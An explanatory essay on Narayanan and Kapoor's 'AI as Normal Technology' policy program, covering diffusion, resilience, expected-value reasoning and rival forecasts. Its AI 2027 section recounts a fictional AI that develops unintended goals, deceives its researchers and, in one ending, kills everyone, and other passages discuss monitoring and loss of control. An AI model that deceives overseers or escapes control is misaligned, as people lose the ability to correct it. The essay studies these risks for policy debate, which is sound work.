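# The Policy Program of AI as Normal Technology

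## What the normal technology view claims

AI as normal technology is a view of where artificial intelligence is heading and what governments should do about it. People who hold it expect AI to change economies over decades, as deeply as electricity or the internet did, and to stay under human control without drastic measures. The name comes from an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, published it on April 14, 2025. They had earlier written *AI Snake Oil*, a book and newsletter on what present-day AI can and cannot do.

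In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy program in which governments prepare society to absorb harm, regulate AI where people use it, collect evidence and help useful applications spread. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few licensed companies. The program rests on claims that readers have often misunderstood, partly because of the word "normal".

### What "normal" means

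Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat AI like other general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy. In a guide they wrote later in 2025 for their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title if it had signaled what they were arguing against.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reject several readings of "normal". It does not mean harmless or predictable. AI companions and "AI psychosis", a harm they link to flattering chatbots, surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had forecast did not happen. Nor does it mean that AI progress will stall. Some readers came to the essay after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they might have missed the point. The two expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities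 keep improving fast. They did not expect a plateau, so a leap in capability is evidence only against people who did. They do not call themselves AI skeptics, and their expectations about AI's effect on work are toward the aggressive end of what economists predict.

"AI as Normal Technology" presents its thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes today's AI as a tool, predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and urges people to keep treating it as a tool and to keep control of it. The paper expects AI to become far more advanced within that period and does not try to predict what comes after. The prediction is a median outcome, and the paper attaches no probabilities to it.

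Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends partly on their policy advice. They expect human control of AI to last partly because they expect people to choose it, and they accept that other choices could lead to a radically different future. This makes the view hard to test. After a catastrophe, a critic could conclude that the theory was wrong, while a defender could conclude that nobody had followed the advice.

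### From a new method to a changed society

The normal technology view centers on a causal chain with four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. It holds that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, and that each stage before that has its own sources of delay. The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work, organizations and law that it needs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan traces software-writing AI through all four stages.

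The process starts with a method, the large language model. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, standard tests with scores. Narayanan thinks AI researchers slow progress even at this stage by herding around popular ideas. For decades, the field sidelined research on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. At this stage, a government can fund research on risks or require developers to be open about their models. It could also decide who may build them, but Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly avoid this.

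Before programmers can rely on a model that writes code, developers must build it into a product, such as a code editor, and close the gap between what the model can do at its best and what it does every time. Benchmarks reveal little about that gap. Narayanan prefers uplift studies, which test how much professionals gain from a product in realistic work. The gap closes slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could put more of them on the road only as fast as safety allowed. Product standards and liability law apply at this stage. A standard might, for instance, bar the code editor from accessing any system its task does not involve.

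Next, individuals begin to use the editor to make simple apps of their own. Surveys can count these people, but Narayanan and Kapoor want to know how many hours they spend and on what. They also dispute the common claim that AI is spreading at record speed. Free and instant access does not remove the learning curve, but governments can shorten it with training and, where the law is uncertain, with clear rules. The 2025 Knight Institute essay gives the example of small drones. After the US Federal Aviation Administration set rules for them in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly.

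Narayanan places "extreme personalization", in which software is routinely fitted to each person, in the last stage, adaptation. No user can bring this about alone, because software firms would need another way to earn money and the law would have to settle who is liable for a faulty app that nobody sold. The historical model is factory electrification, where productivity gains did not appear until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. Legislators can speed up adaptation, as the US Congress did in 2000 when it gave electronic signatures legal force, and they can support people who lose out from the change.

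The stages also feed back into one another because developers learn what to fix from how people use the technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could perfect a system in the laboratory and then transform the economy all at once. Their evidence is mostly historical and comes from a handful of technologies. They concede that a new AI capability now reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, whereas households in the 1990s got internet access gradually as prices fell. They think this has made diffusion slightly faster and made it feel dramatically faster.

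### Slow change and human control are separate arguments

The four-stage chain supports the claim that jobs and output will change gradually, because better models will not remove the obstacles to adoption. It gives much less support to the view's claims about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the AI as Normal Technology guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely different, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other.

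Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the path to it in two steps. Greater capability first gives AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings, and the powerful systems then act against human interests.

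Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents hold the superintelligence view, which is that AI may soon far exceed human abilities, probably after automating AI research, and could escape human control. People who believe this doubt that anyone can keep a vastly capable system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect alignment to stay imperfect and would deny AI systems the power to do catastrophic damage. Most of their methods come from engineering and computer security. Operators give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it for unexpected behavior, install circuit breakers that halt it past a set threshold, and make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

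The argument depends heavily on how well people can perform with AI's help. Narayanan and Kapoor think that on most tasks, though not chess, people using AI will roughly keep up with AI alone. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, AI will be much harder to control because it will be able to outplan or manipulate the people overseeing it.

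The two arguments are also less separate than the guide suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on how organizations adopt technology to explain why a misaligned system would never reach a position of great power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, they argue, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This describes a cautious customer well enough, but it is a poorer description of internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own models inside the company, often before release. There, the newest system may get demanding work from the start.

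People who want to misuse AI don't have to wait for its slow adoption by organizations. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with this point in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted the economic argument but rejected the safety one. They wrote that the risk of misuse depends on the offense-defense balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on how well society has prepared. They think defenders have structural advantages, such as deeper access to their own systems, but they do not expect a smooth transition.

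This concession weakens the view more than its proponents acknowledge. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended. These organizations adopt new tools slowly, so the slow diffusion that protects jobs also delays defense. The concession is also in tension with a line in the 2025 guide that people need not "fret as much" about the speed of capability development, since the time between a new capability and its first harmful use may be short.

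### AI 2027 and the opposite forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known picture of the superintelligence view, happened to come out two weeks before the essay. It lays out a scenario, with dates, of how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group said it aimed for accuracy rather than advocacy.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time). OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI automates AI research, and each generation helps build a more capable one. In 2027 the models take over the coding and then the research, while the human staff watch. China steals a model and stays a few months behind. OpenBrain's AI has acquired long-term goals that nobody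 intended, and researchers find that it has been deceiving them about work that could have exposed those goals.

The AI 2027 summary gives two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the US government deploys the AI throughout its military and policymaking, and once enough robots exist, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the government pools the country's computing power and brings in outside overseers, who detect the misalignment, and the project ends with a superintelligence that answers to a small committee of company leaders and officials. In both endings, the misalignment develops inside one company, at the methods stage of Narayanan's chain, and the later stages barely slow the AI because officials are eager to use it.

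The AI 2027 scenario made dated predictions that can be checked, though a scenario is not itself evidence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a sharper revision on November 10, 2026, forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team, will likely arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecast drew on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

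In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such forecasts by arguing that the limits on what AI can do in the world lie largely outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

### The program and its restatement in 2026

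The policy program has these parts:

- Resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand, limit, recover from and adapt to harm, built up before the harm occurs.
- Use-based regulation: rules that attach to what people use an AI system for, such as driving or medicine, and not to the building of the model.
- Evidence-seeking policy, whose first purpose is to produce information about AI risks, for example through incident reporting. One thing to establish is marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, already make possible.
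- Help for diffusion, including training, open government data and reform of slow institutions.
- Opposition to nonproliferation, which is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licenses or bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify).
- A high bar for extraordinary intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan's term for measures that are precautionary, restrict people not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking.

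On the same day as the new *AI 2027* forecast, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a nonprofit research group with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. They called it STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, gave it four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology with the potential for broad benefits.
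2. The speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
3. Existing institutions are a source of stability, and they need serious reform.
4. Managing AI risks takes a broad portfolio of defenses. Alignment is one part of it, and resilience, now the most neglected, must become central.

A two-by-two chart distinguishes STABL from other views of AI. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives see the power but ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want above all to slow the technology down. In the opposite corner are people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and expect AI to fit around them. STABL belongs in the corner for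 taking both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, this would mean accepting that clinical trials, not drug discovery, hold up new cures, and then looking for ways to make the trials faster.

Some people who fear loss of control would object to where the chart places them. They can take every downstream bottleneck seriously and still worry about what a developer's models do before they reach any of those bottlenecks. STABL's research agenda partly addresses that worry. Its first item is how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor covered in a few lines in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.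 The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

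## Choosing policy when experts disagree about catastrophe

Better measurement may eventually show who is right about loss of control, but governments have to choose policies before then. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the experts to reach agreement. In the 2025 Knight Institute essay, they also warn against compromising between the two sides, because a defense against one kind of risk can make another worse. Allowing only a handful of licensed companies to build powerful AI would let governments watch them closely, which might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market. Open releases spread power more widely but could let a superintelligence loose.

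### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected value

A common way to choose under uncertainty is to maximize expected value. For each policy, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the policy with the highest total. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 then counts the same as a certain loss of 100. If the possible loss is human extinction, even a small probability can justify drastic measures, so the source of that probability matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three possible sources and reject them all.

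Most risk estimates come from past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

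Forecasters can sometimes use a precise model to estimate a probability instead. Poker players can work out their odds from the rules of the game. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some forecasters have tried to predict when AI will match the human brain by estimating how much computation the brain performs, but this doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

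That leaves personal judgment, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters (people with training and strong records in forecasting) tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph. Few people changed their minds, even though the organizers paid participants for persuading others.

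Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, but they doubt that a good record on milestones is strong evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. The habit would affect only about one forecast in a hundred and worsen the forecaster's score very little each time, so under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart.

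Differing values also make it harder to choose a policy. Some people count everyone who might have lived in the future among the losses from extinction, so they think preventing it outweighs everything else at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

The disagreement was just as wide in late 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers go as fast as they can. A month earlier,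 Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, described AI's harms as widespread and multiplying but denied that any of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, blamed the panic over rogue artificial minds on broken metaphors.

### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the uncertainty comes from gaps in our knowledge that further research might fill. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. Further measurements settled the question. By contrast, when an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation is unlikely to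 settle much, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true level is zero and further research could find out. An asteroid's possible collision with Earth can be a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. Catastrophic misalignment is speculative by this definition because it depends on assumptions about how AI systems will behave, which researchers can test.

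"Speculative" sounds more dismissive than its definition is. Astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by taking more measurements, and the same logic supports spending heavily on research into misalignment. But astronomers had seven years' notice and agreed on which measurements would settle the question, while AI researchers have neither advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

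Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, and his colleagues dispute the distinction in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply. They point out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. They argue that an all-knowing observer would put either catastrophe at 0% or 100%, while everyone else has to argue about base rates and how to adjust them. They accept that AI is the harder case but consider the difference one of degree. They add that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns, such as AI eroding social trust, are also speculative.

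This reply blurs the line between the two kinds of risk, but it doesn't make the probabilities more useful for choosing policy. A planner can work with estimates of 16% and 40% because both may well justify the same policy, which is usually not true of estimates that differ a hundredfold. Still, governments restricted nuclear materials without an agreed probability of nuclear war, so the lack of an agreed probability cannot by itself rule out restrictions on AI.

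### Policies that people with different beliefs can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor propose value pluralism and robustness in place of expected value. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept, and avoiding restrictions on freedom that they could reasonably reject. Robustness means preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Unlike licensing, which they think meets neither standard, whistleblower protection meets both because it restricts very little and can expose dangerous conduct whether or not superintelligence is coming.

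Value pluralism rests on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts people owes them a justification, and a forecaster's unexplained hunch does not provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish between requiring a license to develop certain models and spending more on defenses. A citizen who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may resent paying for the defenses, but can still build and use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a government could persuade people who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative risk.

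Narayanan and Kapoor see some evidence for the principle in the fight over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill's opponents included scholars as well as companies with money at stake. In their experience, many of these scholars objected mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority on unconvincing grounds. This shows that legitimacy matters politically, though the scholars could still have been wrong.

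The AI Futures Project asks whether rules against biased AI would pass the same test. People disagree about what counts as unfair treatment, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take discrimination seriously. They could answer that discrimination has identifiable victims today. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the strength of the evidence rather than on whether anyone disputes the belief.

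The principle is also difficult to apply when third parties are in danger. A company that builds a system it might lose control of endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and they can reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This works tolerably well for most harms, because courts can compensate victims and punish offenders afterward, but much less well for a harm so severe that the courts might not survive it.

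Kapoor and Narayanan take a more flexible position in their May 2026 Knight Institute essay. They do not rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for it than for acting on demonstrated harm, especially if a less restrictive policy could address the risk.

Some of the program's own proposals may not be robust. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever happens with AI. They admit that the fourth, which includes promoting open model releases, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it, but cautiously and ready to change course. Reversing a policy of open releases may not be possible, since a government can stop future releases but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

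### A worked example

An example with invented payoffs shows how much these rules can decide. A government chooses between relying on resilience and adding a licensing system for frontier developers. The table scores each policy relative to resilience, so resilience scores zero in both columns.

| Policy | AI is normal | AI is not normal |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing | −10 | +100 |

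If AI is normal, licensing has a value of −10 because it reduces competition and innovation. If AI is not normal, licensing has a value of 100 because it makes a catastrophe less likely. Let *p* be the probability that AI is not normal. The expected value of licensing is 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/11, about 9%.

The 2022 tournament can serve as a rough source for *p*, although it asked about extinction, which is a narrower question. Both medians, 0.38% and 3%, support resilience. But a quarter of AI experts gave estimates of 12% or more, which would support licensing, so the choice of policy depends on which estimates the government accepts.

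Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem, because different averages can favor different policies. Suppose two equally credible advisers put *p* at 0.1% and 30%. The ordinary average is about 15%, which favors licensing. The geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product, is about 1.7%, which favors resilience. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI but warns that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

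The payoffs matter as much as the probability. If licensing gained 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to about 1%. At 10,000 it would be about 0.1%, and licensing would be the better choice even at the median superforecaster's estimate. Better research could reduce the uncertainty in some of these numbers. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Such an exercise could estimate the cost of a given disaster but not its probability.

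A government could instead ignore probabilities and choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between that policy's outcome and the outcome of the best policy in hindsight. The maximum regret is 10 for licensing, if AI turns out to be normal, and 100 for resilience, if it does not. The government would therefore choose licensing, so rejecting probabilities is not enough to justify the program.

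Robustness does not clearly favor resilience here either. Licensing does harm if the belief in superintelligence is wrong, but relying on resilience gives up far more if the belief in normal AI is wrong. One can count the harm from licensing and ignore the loss from relying on resilience only by treating a world without licenses as the starting point.

Narayanan and Kapoor need the further claim that licensing and other forms of nonproliferation would make a catastrophe more likely. If that is true, the +100 in the table becomes a negative number, resilience is better in both columns, and the choice no longer depends on *p*. Suppose instead that when AI is not normal, licensing has only a one-in-four chance of backfiring and losing 100. Its average gain in that column falls to 50, and the threshold for *p* rises to about 17%. If licensing is as likely to backfire as to help, it never has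 the higher expected value. The possibility of a backfire also raises licensing's largest regret to 100, the same as resilience's, so minimizing regret no longer settles the choice.

But the claim that licensing backfires is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation. A commenter on the 2024 essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk and yet so confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. They had said that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked whether those policies should also have to help if the risk is high. This seems a fair requirement, since a policy that works only when the risk is small is not robust.

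### What the early pandemic does and does not prove

Alexander and his colleagues argue that dismissing speculative risks can lead to disaster. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw how quickly cases were multiplying in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that most of the world usually doesn't change very quickly, and that the worst forecasts relied on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China. Cowen was unsure who was right but leaned toward the growthers. The AI Futures Project thinks people make the same error with speculative AI risk when they are deeply uncertain but end up acting as if they were "certain that it's safe".

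COVID was an easier case than AI. Epidemiologists had past pandemics to study, models of contagion and daily case counts, so Narayanan and Kapoor's standards would have favored the growthers. Alexander and his colleagues anticipate this answer and reply that many people at the time still insisted there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic. Their reply is a good warning about how officials may use the word "speculative", but a weak objection to the definition. They also chose the example with hindsight. They acknowledge that other scares, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing, and say they only want people to use the best tools available for deciding under uncertainty.

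Narayanan and Kapoor do not advise governments to assume that AI is safe. In March 2020, growthers and base-raters could both have supported stockpiling masks and developing tests, which is roughly what resilience means. They would have disagreed about closing businesses based on a forecast. The analogy counts against the program only if preparation would not be enough, which the AI Futures Project believes would be true against a superintelligence.

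Lind (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the pandemic in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, arguing against rushed regulation, and would rely mainly on existing laws, modified where necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor have not answered Alexander in detail. They wrote in the AI as Normal Technology guide that the reply mostly talked past them and that common ground on policy mattered more than agreement in beliefs.

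Experts who disagree about catastrophe might still agree to prepare for restrictions without imposing them yet. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, criticize precautionary regulation because it gives little guidance on what to regulate and may delay useful innovation. They want governments to build strong regulatory institutions now, with flexible powers and access to the information they would need to act. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%, but they agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case.

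To add preparation to the worked example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that it loses 1 point if AI is normal and gains 50 if it is not, because the warning may come too late to secure the full 100. If licensing does not backfire, preparation has the highest expected value of the three policies when *p* is between about 2% and 15%. A government minimizing its largest regret would still choose licensing, unless preparation could secure more than 90 of the 100 points. That would require officials to recognize the danger and get restrictions working before a developer lost control.

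## Resilience as the main defense

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic AI risks. They borrowed the idea from Marchant and Stevens (2017), two law scholars at Arizona State University, whose *Resilience* defines it most simply as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient electricity network, for example, leaves relatively few homes without power during a storm and restores it quickly.

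### Four ways to govern a risky technology

Marchant and Stevens compare four approaches by whether each takes effect before or after harm occurs and whether it lets a technology go ahead or holds it back. They give an example of a case that suits each.

| | Lets the technology go ahead | Holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (a flu virus modified to spread more easily) |
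| After harm | Resilience (AI) | Liability (a self-driving car crash) |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger from data and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits a new chemical because laboratories can test it on cells and animals. When there is little data, the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Estimates of the danger from dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic chemicals, have differed by a factor of 1,600 even when based on the same experimental evidence.

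Precaution holds a technology back until its developer has shown that it is safe, which can mean losing its benefits needlessly. Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, but victims have to prove who that was. Marchant and Stevens imagine someone with lung damage from inhaling carbon nanotubes. Many companies use the material, and the damage may take decades to appear, by which time the responsible company may have closed.

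Resilience means accepting that some harms will come as a surprise and preparing to limit them. A government might monitor products after their release, stockpile supplies, require backup systems, or make sure someone can switch off a dangerous product.

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience more broadly. In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, it includes measures that make harm less likely after a shock such as the theft of a powerful model. An email filter that stops a scam before anyone reads it fits this definition, although Marchant and Stevens would probably call it prevention. The broader definition makes resilience more plausible as the main defense because it includes a good deal of prevention.

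Marchant and Stevens recommend a mix of all four approaches. In a summary of their article, the ASU College of Law stresses that resilience should not entirely replace risk analysis and precaution. Marchant and Stevens make an exception for risks that are both serious and irreversible, where the case for precaution is much stronger, so they would allow research on modified flu viruses only under the strictest safeguards, if at all.

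The 2017 classification placed AI under resilience because the danger from superintelligence seemed "diffuse and distant" at the time. Someone who expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 could apply the same rule and put frontier AI in the same category as the flu virus. The classification depends on how large and how close the danger is, so it can't settle the dispute.

### What the program would build

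Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three of their four groups of resilience measures "no regret" policies.

| Group | Examples | Meant to help in any future? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | Support for a free press and fair labor markets | Yes |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation, AI literacy | Yes |
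| Warning and defense | Early warning systems, defenses against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading control over AI | More competition, including open model releases; wide access to AI for defense; many regulators instead of one | No. These could make a superintelligence harder to control |

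Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people on both sides can agree on everything except spreading control. There are signs that they can. In November 2025, the two wrote an article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with people who had written *AI 2027*. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute names transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety research as points of agreement, but reports that the US federal government had not taken concrete action on any of them.

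"No regret" is too strong a label for some of the defensive measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that AI built for defense can also help attackers. For example, a program that helps software owners find and fix flaws can also help criminals find the same flaws.

The distinction between the groups is also slight. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it safe in any future to give defenders incentives to adopt AI, but not to make AI widely available for defense. The difference may be the form of access, since a developer can cut off a hospital that uses its online service but not one that has downloaded the model.

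The case for having many regulators has a similar weakness. Marchant and Stevens favor what they call polycentricity, in which several independent bodies can respond to a problem, because they react faster together than a single authority would. Narayanan and Kapoor would ideally like regulators to compete. If AI remains a normal technology, one regulator's mistake does limited damage and the others can learn from it. But if a system could escape human control, one lenient regulator might be enough to allow it. The AI Futures Project takes that possibility seriously because it expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

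### Why defenses belong downstream of the model

Most of the program's technical defenses would operate where attacks reach their targets, rather than in the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why with the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a message to trick someone into giving up a password or other access.

Suppose an attacker wants to hack into a large company. The attacker asks an AI model to scan social media profiles, then to pick out employees who have posted personal information, and then to write each of them a friendly, persuasive email that mentions this information. A marketing team might make the same requests. The harm comes from how the attacker's own software combines the answers, and the model has no access to that software.

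Developers have poor options for preventing phishing within the model itself. If the model refuses to write persuasive emails, marketers lose a useful tool, but if it writes them, it also helps attackers. Developers could let the model examine users' private information to judge their intentions, but that would break the security principle of giving a system only the access it needs and would give thieves another way to reach the data.

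To defend against phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and staff training. These defenses can work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still think alignment is worthwhile, partly because it slows down casual attackers.

The argument is persuasive for the email but weaker for the attack as a whole. The last step in Narayanan and Kapoor's version is to use stolen login details to exploit accounts, which a model could reasonably refuse to do. A company hosting the model might also notice a suspicious pattern across many requests.

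In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider similar monitoring by cloud companies, which could check customers' identities and look for signs of misuse. They warn that privacy law, cost and technical problems might make this unworkable. An attacker could also avoid the monitoring by running an open-weight model on private hardware.

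Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give another reason not to rely on the model alone. Users can make a model more capable after its release by giving it better tools, restricted data or more computing power for each answer. With one such technique, a small open-weight model performed as well as larger reasoning models. Tests before release can therefore miss what a model will later be able to do.

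But they treat resilience as a complement to oversight of models, the products built on them, the companies involved and cloud services, not as the main defense. The phishing example supports this more modest position just as well. It shows that safeguards inside a model are not enough, but it doesn't show that governments should give them a minor role.

### Who has to act, and who pays

Resilience requires work from far more people than restricting a few AI companies would. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to fund defenses, coordinate agencies, build early warning systems and quickly tell vulnerable organizations about new threats. Schools, hospitals, power companies and small businesses would need help with red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points. Governments could also reward people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry.

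Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies. The costs then fall mainly on taxpayers and the organizations under threat. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) raise the objection that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else responsible for adjusting to it.

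Marchant and Stevens offer a partial answer. US law requires hazardous waste facilities to set money aside for future problems when they first apply for a permit. A government could similarly make AI developers post a bond or buy insurance. This would give developers a reason to reduce risks, but Marchant and Stevens acknowledge that it would work like a tax on the new technology and burden small companies most.

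Governments neglected resilience long before modern AI, for example by spending too little on pandemic prevention. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute much of this neglect to politics. Resilience needs legislation, money and patient cooperation between agencies, while a president can restrict AI companies without waiting for Congress. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that created the risk, which many people find morally satisfying.

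Bengio and colleagues add an economic explanation. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single organization has enough reason to pay for it. AI developers also bear only part of the cost of the risks they create.

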